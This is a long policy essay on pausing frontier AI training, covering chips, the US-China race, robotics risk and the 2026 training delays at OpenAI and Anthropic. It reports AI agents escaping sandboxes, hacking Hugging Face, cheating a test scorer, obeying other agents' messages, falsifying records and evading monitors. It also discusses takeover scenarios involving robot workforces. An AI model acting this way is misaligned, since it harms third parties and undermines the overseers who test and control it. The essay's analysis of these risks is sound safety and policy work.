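Under the hardwired pause, manufacturers would stop making the chips that robot developers use for training. The proposal includes internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and open work. Robot companies could perhaps train there, but they would have to reveal their methods to competitors and wait their turn. Developers could train many models of π0's size even in a small preserve, and could run some simulations on ordinary computers.

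A finished robot could use inference-only chips for its daily work. Chips with one model built in would suit machines that do the same job for years. They wouldn't suit the kind of robot that Jun Jin wants, which keeps learning from experience, because learning changes the model's parameters. Investors who moved into robotics because of a pause would want to know in advance which chips the companies could use, and for how long.

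### Would a US-only pause give China the lead?

Most of these plans work best if China joins. Without China, the United States would have to weigh the safety gained against the lead it gave up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US is four to eight months ahead. It also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, taking into account Chinese companies' dependence on American models and research. Scher and colleagues expect a pause by the US alone to gain only around six months.

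ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, tries to measure this dependence. It puts China six or seven months behind the US, and estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese laboratories couldn't follow American ones. The calculation comes largely from IFP. Leading US laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese laboratories seem to recover half of that lead through distillation. The benefit of following is probably larger than this, because practice tasks and specialised data become much cheaper a few months after American companies first buy them.

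But after a halt, Chinese laboratories could still distil the last American models, so they might reach today's American level in less than a year and slow down only after that.

An external inference minimum could help Chinese laboratories by putting more American output on sale. According to ChinaTalk, Alibaba collected data from Claude in a campaign of 151 million exchanges, aimed at software engineering and long tasks. Anthropic says new safeguards, which include hiding its models' full reasoning, seem to have cut the data such campaigns obtain by 90–99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. A developer who uses Claude to write software can still see the code it produces and the actions it takes, and Chinese laboratories can train on those. A government that made companies sell more inference would need to check more carefully who was buying it.

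The 70% and 25% minimums would also use up most of America's advantage in compute. If Chinese laboratories put 60% of their compute into research too, a twelvefold cut would reduce the American advantage in research compute from 16 times to about 1.3 times. The lead would shrink less than those figures suggest, because each further improvement takes several times more compute. If a factor of 16 is worth 13 months, a twelvefold cut would shorten the lead by nearly 12 months and a sixfold cut by about eight. The US might lead by 13 or 14 months if China couldn't follow, so between one and six months would remain. This arithmetic is rough, but it fits the argument in ChinaTalk that limits on compute would remove much of the US lead but not all of it.

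The risk of theft might favour slowing down. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out a determined government. If they raced ahead, China could steal a superhuman system soon after they built it, and they would lose their lead when it mattered most. If they slowed down and improved their security, they might have a larger lead later. This works only if they use the time for security, and none of the minimums requires them to.

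Dario Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. In a passage Lifland quotes, he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and that he believes companies can build AI safely. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead allows, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume at the slowest speed that kept them ahead.

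In Fist, Khan and colleagues' *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, IFP favors preparing before asking anyone to slow down. It recommends speeding up work on verification and extending the American lead over China, which would give the United States more time to manage risks and a stronger position in talks. It opposes measures that put more careful countries at a disadvantage. However, a longer American lead might make China less willing to trust an agreement, even if it made China more eager to have one.

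Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security firm Gladstone AI, doubts there will be a treaty. He says in Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the US Senate would have to ratify it, and that nobody yet has the technology to verify confidently that China has stopped. He expects the US and Chinese presidents to negotiate directly after an AI disaster with a large death toll. Inspectors would then need working verification tools within weeks, so his objection is also a reason to develop them now.

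Holliday agrees that political will may be the hardest part. Krueger, who runs a non-profit that warns the public about AI, thinks American voters already want a pause. He points out that 40 of the 41 ballot measures on data centres in November 2026 went against the industry. But some of those voters may just have wanted lower electricity bills. A ban on data centres would also limit the deployment that a hardwired pause is supposed to protect, so opponents of data centres and supporters of inference-only chips may not stay allies for long.

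If the US can safely stop for only about a year, it can't complete a hardwired pause alone, because the new chips would take longer to arrive. It could impose an inference minimum immediately and lift it if China came too close to catching up. A year would be long enough for companies to switch existing chips to serving customers, but too short to justify building a new robot factory.

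## Risks from wider deployment and from robots

A company that moved its chips from training to serving customers would stop making more capable models, but it would run many more copies of its existing models. Whether that makes people safer depends on how much harm those models can do. The clearest evidence comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers.

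### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI tested how well several models could exploit software weaknesses using ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions, ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarms went off on 19 July, and it connected the two events the next day. It found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

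Two investigators from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents divided up the work, with one sending hundreds of assignments to others. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

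As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours, agents had found a way to produce the right flag for any task without solving it. But some had read about the test online and concluded that the automatic scorer would reject flags obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating, so the agents could have submitted their flags days earlier and passed.

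Some agents noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face lay outside their task. One reasoned that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems and paused, but continued after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Others refused to take part. If firms deploy agents widely, agents from different companies will exchange messages constantly, so this readiness to treat another agent's message as permission could matter as much as the hacking.

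The investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. The investigators' records missed a small part of the activity, and OpenAI could remove confidential details, although METR says it noted every removal that was important to its conclusions.

### Would a training pause have prevented it?

A ban on larger models probably wouldn't have prevented the activity, because the main model involved was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used that model only for internal research. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol itself accounted for about 5% of the activity.

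How OpenAI trained the model may have mattered more than its size. During a training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this behaviour. The agents also sent each other more unauthorised messages. A pause that covered reinforcement learning might therefore have stopped the model from picking up these habits, though OpenAI says only that they may have contributed to its behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR suggests testing this by removing parts of the training data and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

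The table lists what contributed in July and what a pause on more capable models would do about it.

| Contributing factor | Effect of a pause |
|---|---|
| A very capable and persistent model | Prevents more capable successors but leaves this one |
| Training that reinforced cheating | Ends it only if the pause covers reinforcement learning |
| Very long reasoning | May increase it, because more chips are available for inference |
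| Impossible tasks | None |
| Missing safeguards and monitoring | None, unless companies use the time to add them |

Long reasoning complicates the proposal, because the agents mainly responsible for the incident used an enormous amount of it, and moving chips out of training would let companies run more of it. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classes what a model gains from extra inference, tools or surrounding software as "non-model gains", meaning improvements that don't require a better base model. These cost little compared with training, and a developer can't predict them all.

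Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, conclude that tests before release will catch a shrinking share of the risk. Their position paper contains no experiments, and they acknowledge the objection that the base model still limits what additions to it can achieve. A training pause would keep that limit fixed while users gradually got closer to it.

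The agents broke out during a test in which OpenAI hadn't applied the protections it uses for customers' agents. When it later repeated this kind of test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. It also found that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. These are OpenAI's claims about its own safeguards, and the outside investigators didn't examine how well they work.

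Wider deployment can offset even a reduction that large. If safeguards make a dangerous act 100 times rarer and companies run 100 times as many agents in similar situations, the expected number of such acts stays the same. Few customers will ask an agent to do an impossible hacking task, but many will give it other tasks that are broken or impossible.

Other companies' models have behaved similarly. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta have both reported escapes from test environments. The UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cyber tests. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the actions included attempts to create fake online identities. OpenAI expects that openly available models will soon have abilities comparable to those of its July agents, and anyone who downloads such a model can run it without the developer's safeguards.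 A pause at the frontier wouldn't stop less advanced developers from reaching that level.

The best argument for a pause here is that the July agents were clumsy in ways that more capable successors may not be. They got in the way of one another's work. Some falsified parts of their own records, but Greenblatt says every case the investigators saw was a test that was easy to notice.

A pause would also stop attackers from getting better models for a few years, while security teams used existing ones to find and fix weaknesses. Hugging Face needed AI to analyse the July attack. According to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, co-founder Thomas Wolf said the company switched to an open model because safety restrictions on closed models prevented it from using them for the analysis. He also said the agents stole no critical data.

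People close to the incident disagree about what it implies for the largest risks. One investigator, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI near zero, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). The incident can't settle the disagreement, because a single break-in can't show how often escapes lead to disasters.

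### When a model controls a machine

Goemans and colleagues use the term "embodiment gain" for the abilities a model acquires when someone connects it to sensors and actuators (the motors and other parts that move a machine). The model's mistakes then have physical effects. Someone who tricks a robot into ignoring its rules may get it to hit a person or drop something heavy, rather than just produce text as a chatbot would.

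Tests of a model alone can miss dangers that arise when it controls a robot. A model could correctly answer 1,000 written questions about kitchen safety, and its developer still wouldn't know whether it would mistake a hand for a towel when steam covers the robot's camera, or whether the arm could stop in time. The danger comes from the combination of model, camera, arm and room, so somebody has to test them together. Goemans and colleagues recommend that model developers work with hardware manufacturers to understand how people will use the robots and what could go wrong.

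Jun Jin recommends robots that keep learning after they leave the factory, but these would be even harder to test. A robot that was safe when inspectors approved it might be unsafe a year later, because new lessons can overwrite old ones, including safety training, and a malicious user could feed it bad data.

*Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) summarises the views of a panel of car, robotics and safety specialists at an engineering conference. The panel thought that many machines impress in demonstrations but struggle in daily use, where lighting, maintenance and people's behaviour differ. For example, a model trained on sharp simulated images may fail on a real robot with a cheaper camera. Nobody can list every situation in advance, so the panel wants companies to combine several kinds of evidence, such as simulations and records from real use, and give each machine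 clear operating limits and a safe fallback. These conclusions rest on expert judgement, not on data about how often robots hurt people.

A two-legged humanoid may fall on somebody if it loses power, whereas a robot bolted to the floor can usually stop safely.

In a large fleet, even very rare accidents add up. Suppose a robot performs 1,000 actions a day and one action in a million injures someone. A single robot would injure someone about once every three years, but a fleet of 100,000 would injure 100 people a day. Published success rates, such as the 98% from the Chinese car-parts workshop, don't measure the risk of injury, because they count harmless failures and leave out injuries that happen while a robot loads a part successfully.

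Many accidents might also happen at the same time. Goemans and colleagues warn of a "monoculture", in which many systems depend on one or a few models and share their hidden flaws. If a thousand warehouses used the same robot model, a bad update could disrupt all of them at once. An attacker who took over the service that directs or updates the robots might get control of the whole fleet. The July agents broke into servers, not robots, but OpenAI concluded that its models can now find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems, and a robot fleet relies on systems like these.

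Safety rules lag behind the technology. According to Li and colleagues, regulators wrote many of them before machines that learn became common, so companies may not know what evidence they need or who is liable after an accident. Rigid rules can also make machines less safe. For instance, a self-driving car may have to cross a double yellow line to avoid a hazard. The panel would therefore prefer that companies explain openly which rules their machines prioritize.

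A pause could give standards bodies several years to write rules for one generation of models. But a surge in robotics funding could put robots into homes and factories before the rules were ready.

### Would robots make people unnecessary?

A more remote danger is that robots could end an AI system's dependence on people. AI Impacts points out that a system that killed everyone today would probably doom itself too, because people run the power plants that supply its electricity. Even a hostile system therefore has a reason to keep people alive, and people have some power over it. A large enough workforce of capable robots would remove both protections.

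Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators in July, has proposed watching for when this becomes possible. In Planned Obsolescence, she defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to maintain the power grid, repair its robots and eventually mine quartz to make new chips. She thinks AI will more likely than not reach this point within ten years.

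Cotra notes that even a very capable AI system might not get the robots it needed in time if people still built and maintained the power plants. The timing therefore depends partly on how widely companies deploy AI and robots, and the redirected money would pay for that deployment.

Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, disagree sharply about when AI will become self-sufficient. Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics, puts the chance of this happening within 20 years below 10%, and his median estimate is 50 years. His example is Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that seemed to work well six years ago but still aren't everywhere. Humanoids are much harder to build, because the human hand is extremely sensitive and precise and a human body can work for decades. Lee expects that producing 100 million to a billion affordable robots will take another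 10–20 years after somebody builds a prototype with all the abilities of a person.

If shipments of humanoid robots doubled every year from about 20,000 in 2025, they would reach 100 million a year in a little over 12 years, or in about six if they quadrupled every year. But Cotra and Lee don't agree that today's humanoids are good enough for such a trend to have started.

Repairs could keep robots dependent on people for longer. If each robot broke down once a week and a technician could fix 25 a week, a million robots would need 40,000 technicians. Lee also mentions jobs that are scattered and hard to automate completely, such as replacing cables on telephone poles. A machine may do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but someone still has to be there to do the rest.

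The danger could begin before all of these jobs disappear. Cotra guesses that AI now depends on the work of tens of millions of people. If that number fell to a few thousand, a hostile system might be able to coerce them or find enough willing helpers.

Cotra and Lee also disagree about what robots lack most. Cotra suspects that their "brains" are a bigger problem than their bodies. If she is right, pausing frontier training would delay self-sufficient AI even if factories kept making humanoids, but the first better model after the pause would have more of them to control. Lee puts more emphasis on hands, durability and repair costs. If he is right, robotics funding would go directly towards removing the obstacles that keep AI dependent on people.

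*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that people would see a hostile AI system building an ordinary robot workforce and attack it before it was complete. Mines and factories are hard to hide, and governments can inspect them or limit how many robots the factories make, as *AI 2040* proposes.

The essay makes a possible exception for a world in which every household already has a robot. People would have built the robot workforce themselves for ordinary reasons, and it wouldn't look suspicious until the machines stopped obeying. Publicly subsidized mass production would move society toward that world, so governments would need to consider limits while robots were still selling well and causing little trouble.

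Limits on robots would block only one route to a takeover. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly gain control while people, perhaps threatened or deceived, still did essential physical work for them. She also thinks very capable systems might invent tiny self-copying machines to replace conventional robots, though Lee expects such technology to take decades.

Humanoids as limited as today's seem unlikely to cause any of this during a three-year pause. Accidents and security flaws are more immediate reasons for caution.

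### Learning from use and becoming dependent on it

Supporters of deployment can argue that people learn to run AI safely by using it. The July incident partly supports this. OpenAI learned that its agents kept working on impossible tasks when they should have stopped, and that they trusted one another too easily. It is now training models to reduce both behaviors.

But OpenAI had earlier chances to learn. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't realise how significant this was, and the tests resumed after some repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Experience helps only if somebody recognises a problem and has the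 authority to stop the work.

Most businesses that use AI would be less able than OpenAI to support an investigation. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A hospital or warehouse that rents a model can't give anyone access to the model's training data. OpenAI's lessons came from a test, so wider deployment isn't the only way to learn them. Companies could use some of the chips freed by a pause to test existing models more rigorously and in better isolation.

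Acting on the lessons of deployment also requires training. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to teach models to stop safely or question an instruction, so a ban on all training would leave known faults in every deployed model. A pause would need an exception for corrections that don't make a model more capable. With that exception, what people learned about a model would be more valuable during a pause than it is now, because it would stay useful for years.

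People could also become more dependent on the models over the same years. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving only the machines and textbooks. He thinks restarting the factories might take decades, because the workers know much that they have never written down. Companies that replace people with AI could lose this kind of knowledge more gradually, especially if they stop hiring beginners.

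Cotra replies that developers would train AI on such knowledge, since automating the work would be profitable. That would keep the factories running but deepen the dependence, because the AI would have skills that people had lost.

Dependence can also make small failures spread. Goemans and colleagues give the example of financial markets, where many AI agents react to one another and an error can escalate. If the staff who used to do the work have left, there may be nobody to take over while engineers look for the cause.

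Competition makes it harder to stop relying on AI, because a business that returned to human workers might lose customers to rivals that kept using it. Ajeya Cotra describes an extreme version, well after AI becomes self-sufficient, in which every country relies completely on an automated military. In her scenario, a country that switched off its own systems would be defenceless, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

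Organisations can limit their dependence on AI if they start early. A hospital could work without its AI for one day every few months, see which skills its staff were losing and keep enough experienced people to preserve those skills. This would use up some of the savings that led the hospital to adopt AI, so many organisations probably wouldn't do it unless a regulator or insurer required it.

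## The training delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models twice in 2026, first for two weeks and then for 11 days. Anthropic put off the start of its next large model by at least six weeks. Both companies slowed down to improve security and safety, and they kept selling their existing models throughout. Nobody has reported that either moved people or chips into customer service or robotics. The delays are therefore better evidence of how rivalry limits a pause than of how companies would use the savings.

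### OpenAI's two halts

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed these jobs individually and restarted the ones it judged safe. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for customers. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs and tests continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on products for customers also continued.

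On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber abilities in Astra, a model it hadn't yet released, which gave it another reason to slow down. OpenAI considers a model's cyber abilities critical if, with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Its safety framework required stronger safeguards before the company went any further. The company told the government about the delay voluntarily, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

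On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level. OpenAI had restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. A rule based only on the size of a training run would have required the smaller runs to restart first.

The second halt came in September. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that, during training, an agent got out of an environment that OpenAI believed had no internet access and reached another company's chatbot. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) reported for the Associated Press that news of the halt came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer.

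OpenAI's later account fits the chatbot better. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause therefore began about 20 September, several days before the disclosure about federal websites. But OpenAI didn't announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so for three weeks outsiders could easily have thought the pause was still on.

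### What happened to GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its best model, because it wasn't satisfied with how well the new model stayed within its authorised task or how it reported its work to users. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI postponed the release or abandoned it, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) uses both "held back" and "scrapped".

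On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares it with GPT-6 Astra and doesn't mention GPT-6.1 Astra, which suggests that GPT-6.1 Astra never went on general sale. OpenAI did sell GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model from the same generation. It isn't clear whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a corrected version of the model OpenAI held back or a separate one.

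Customers don't seem to have lost much. The new Astra appeared about eight weeks after the September halt began. By OpenAI's own measurements, it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Its price per token was also 20% lower. A supporter of a real pause would point out that OpenAI was selling a more capable model before the end of the year.

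### Anthropic's longer delay

One of Anthropic's more serious delays was to a release, not a training run. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

Anthropic first disclosed the delay to pre-training in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. Among the risks to investors, it mentioned that it had recently put off pre-training a new base model by more than a month to better protect the model's parameters from theft. On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei wrote in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pre-training would move from November to January, or later if safety work hadn't progressed enough. He said that no particular incident had caused the delay,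 according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimates, however, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research continued. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, and Amodei accepts that they will make up for some of the lost time.

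Both assessments could be right. A company that launches a model six weeks late may lose customers to a rival, even if the delay barely changes when the industry as a whole reaches dangerous abilities. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, losing six weeks of work means losing as much progress as the company used to make in about three months.

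### Where the staff and chips went

Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards, and UA.News reports that more than 100 other employees were in the process of moving. The company now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters and has dealt with over 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems.

OpenAI rebuilt its research environments and moved its safety and alignment work into the secure ones first. It also spent a vast amount of computing power on teams of agents that tried to break out, according to Business Standard. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service still connected to the outside. One was a serious flaw in Brotli, a compression tool used in a lot of web software, so the work also benefited people outside OpenAI.

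None of these accounts mentions robots or a push to serve more customers. Because Anthropic pools its compute, it may have used some idle training chips to serve customers without anyone reporting it, but the computing time freed would have been modest. At the spending rates given earlier, six weeks of all Anthropic's research compute costs about $3 billion. If final training runs take 10–23% of that, as Denain and Wu found at other companies, the delay freed perhaps $300–700 million of computing time. Anthropic will also need the chips back in January.

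OpenAI's experience suggests that monitoring could take up some of the chips a pause moved to deployment. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors. If customers' agents needed the same protection, about 83 of every 100 chips freed by a pause could serve customers, and the other 17 would run the monitoring. OpenAI already monitors Astra's reasoning and actions when customers use it, although the overhead there may be different.

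### Why a company hesitates to stop alone

Suppose two companies, A and B, must each decide whether to pause. The numbers in this table are invented. Each combines a company's profit with the value it places on avoiding a disaster, and higher is better.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| A continues | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

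A does better by continuing whether B pauses (8 instead of 6) or continues (3 instead of 1). B faces the same choice, so both continue and get 3 each, although both would prefer to pause together and get 6 each.

OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless slowed down without waiting for anyone else, probably because they expected to benefit themselves. After July, OpenAI could have lost customers and faced lawsuits and hostile laws if there had been another break-in. Suppose this risk lowers the payoff from continuing by 4 points. A then gets 4 by continuing while B pauses and −1 if both continue, so A does better by pausing whatever B does.

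That reason to pause lasts only until the company fixes the weakness in its systems. The numbers in the table then return to their original values, and the company resumes training, much as OpenAI did after 11 days. A three-year pause would need something else to make continuing unattractive, such as a law with heavy penalties.

The table also assumes that both companies would like a joint pause, but Amodei may not want one. An agreement that included China would answer his fear that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he also rejects a pause because of AI's great benefits and because he believes companies can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) wants Amodei to state plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined, and presumes that he wouldn't.

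### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a richer version of the problem, in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill level minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of being safe and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

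A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if its enmity is 0, and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1.

If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, each of n teams ends up choosing this level of safety, or 1 if the formula gives more than 1:

safety = μ / (n × e)

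With μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, two teams would both choose complete safety, while five teams would each choose a safety level of 0.4, leaving a 60% chance of disaster. More rivals and more enmity make the race more dangerous, and it becomes safer when skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

The result changes when two teams know each other's skill. The less skilled team can still win by taking fewer precautions than the leader. To remove that temptation, the leader lowers its own safety level to the skill gap divided by enmity. With a skill gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. If enmity falls to 0.2, it chooses 1, which is complete safety.

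Information about rivals can therefore make the race more dangerous. In the example with two teams and an enmity of 0.5, there is no risk as long as the teams know nothing. If they learn each other's skill, the chance of disaster averages about 42%, because the leader has to cut corners whenever the race is close.

### How the models compare with events

The race model helps explain why a leader has some room to be cautious. Anthropic held Mythos back when it thought it was several months ahead, and gave up part of that lead. Its six-week delay is also shorter than the few months that Amodei says usually separate American companies.

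He also estimates that those companies are at most six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. His enmity, in the model's sense, seems much greater towards authoritarian governments than towards OpenAI. If so, the lead over China may limit his caution more than the lead over American rivals does.

Real companies sell one AI system after another and can recover from a bad quarter, whereas a team in the model has only one chance to win, so short delays are easier for companies than the model implies. But the closer a company believes it is to an AI that can build its own successors, the more its situation resembles a single race.

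Rivals behaved much as the payoff table predicts. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support after Amodei's first essay in September. Freedom Bunker reports that Google then released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* had already contrasted OpenAI's first halt with Meta's decision to continue.

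Governments didn't offer a way to end the race either. In September President Trump agreed with Xi Jinping, China's president, to share information on AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and meant to stay there. Alberto writes that Xi dismissed Amodei's call as a "Cold War playbook". Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the call as an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect an American monopoly. In the race model's terms, both governments placed a very low value on the other side's victory.

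### The two proposals of 30 November

Amodei and Altman both responded to this problem on 30 November by asking for rules that would bind their competitors too.

Amodei wants Congress to pass a law under which public agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block their training or release. He also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to develop the next one. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait for any new model that advances the frontier, and it exempts safety work.

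The waiting period would matter little today but a great deal if AI research sped up sharply. Suppose the first generation of models takes 120 days to develop and each generation halves the time needed for the next. Ten generations would then take about 240 days. A 14-day wait between generations would extend that to about a year, and a 90-day wait would extend it to almost three years. A company could still use older models for its research during the wait, so the real delay would be shorter.

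Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours later. They propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, which society could raise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. At each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before going further. The first test would be whether people could still monitor the models. Altman admitted that this was "not a natural position" for him, in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

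OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A limit on perplexity would therefore still let companies improve a model's results by having it reason for longer.

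Diario TI also points out that Altman and Brockman don't explain where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Without a penalty, the agreement would not change the choices in the payoff table.

OpenAI has decided to publish its own perplexity figures to encourage a shared standard. This could be dangerous under the race model, in which companies that learn they are nearly level may take fewer precautions. Companies deciding whether to pause need to know instead whether their rivals have stopped. OpenAI complained in the same essay that it makes major safety decisions without knowing what standards other laboratories follow.

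Outside evaluators who work inside the companies could supply some of that information. Both companies promised in September to admit them, but thezvi reports that neither has given them the full access an employee has. In a trial review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found, among other problems, a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its safeguards for customers, but the reviewers haven't verified this.

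### Do the leaders want a slowdown for their own benefit?

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that would protect their profits. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that only labs with large legal teams could cope with such rules, so the leading companies would write them and keep everyone else out. He also objects that Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

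The suspicion predates Anthropic's share sale. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) describes critics who saw Amodei as a "doomer" trying to slow AI and shut out competitors. The suspicion has grown because one of the two essays appeared two months before the listing and the other 11 days after.

Tech Trenches objects that only Anthropic can confirm the delay, because nobody outside the company saw the original date in November or will see training begin. Anthropic also launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models in November, before the listing. Tech Trenches still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

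The companies reply that caution has cost them money. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead", and OpenAI says its September halt hurt its competitive position. Neither gives a figure. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing at its own expense, and that on other occasions it had little choice.

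Some of Amodei's proposals would hurt Anthropic. He opposes any federal law that stops states from setting stricter safety rules, and he wants AI companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules. A lobbyist for established companies would usually ask for the opposite on both points.

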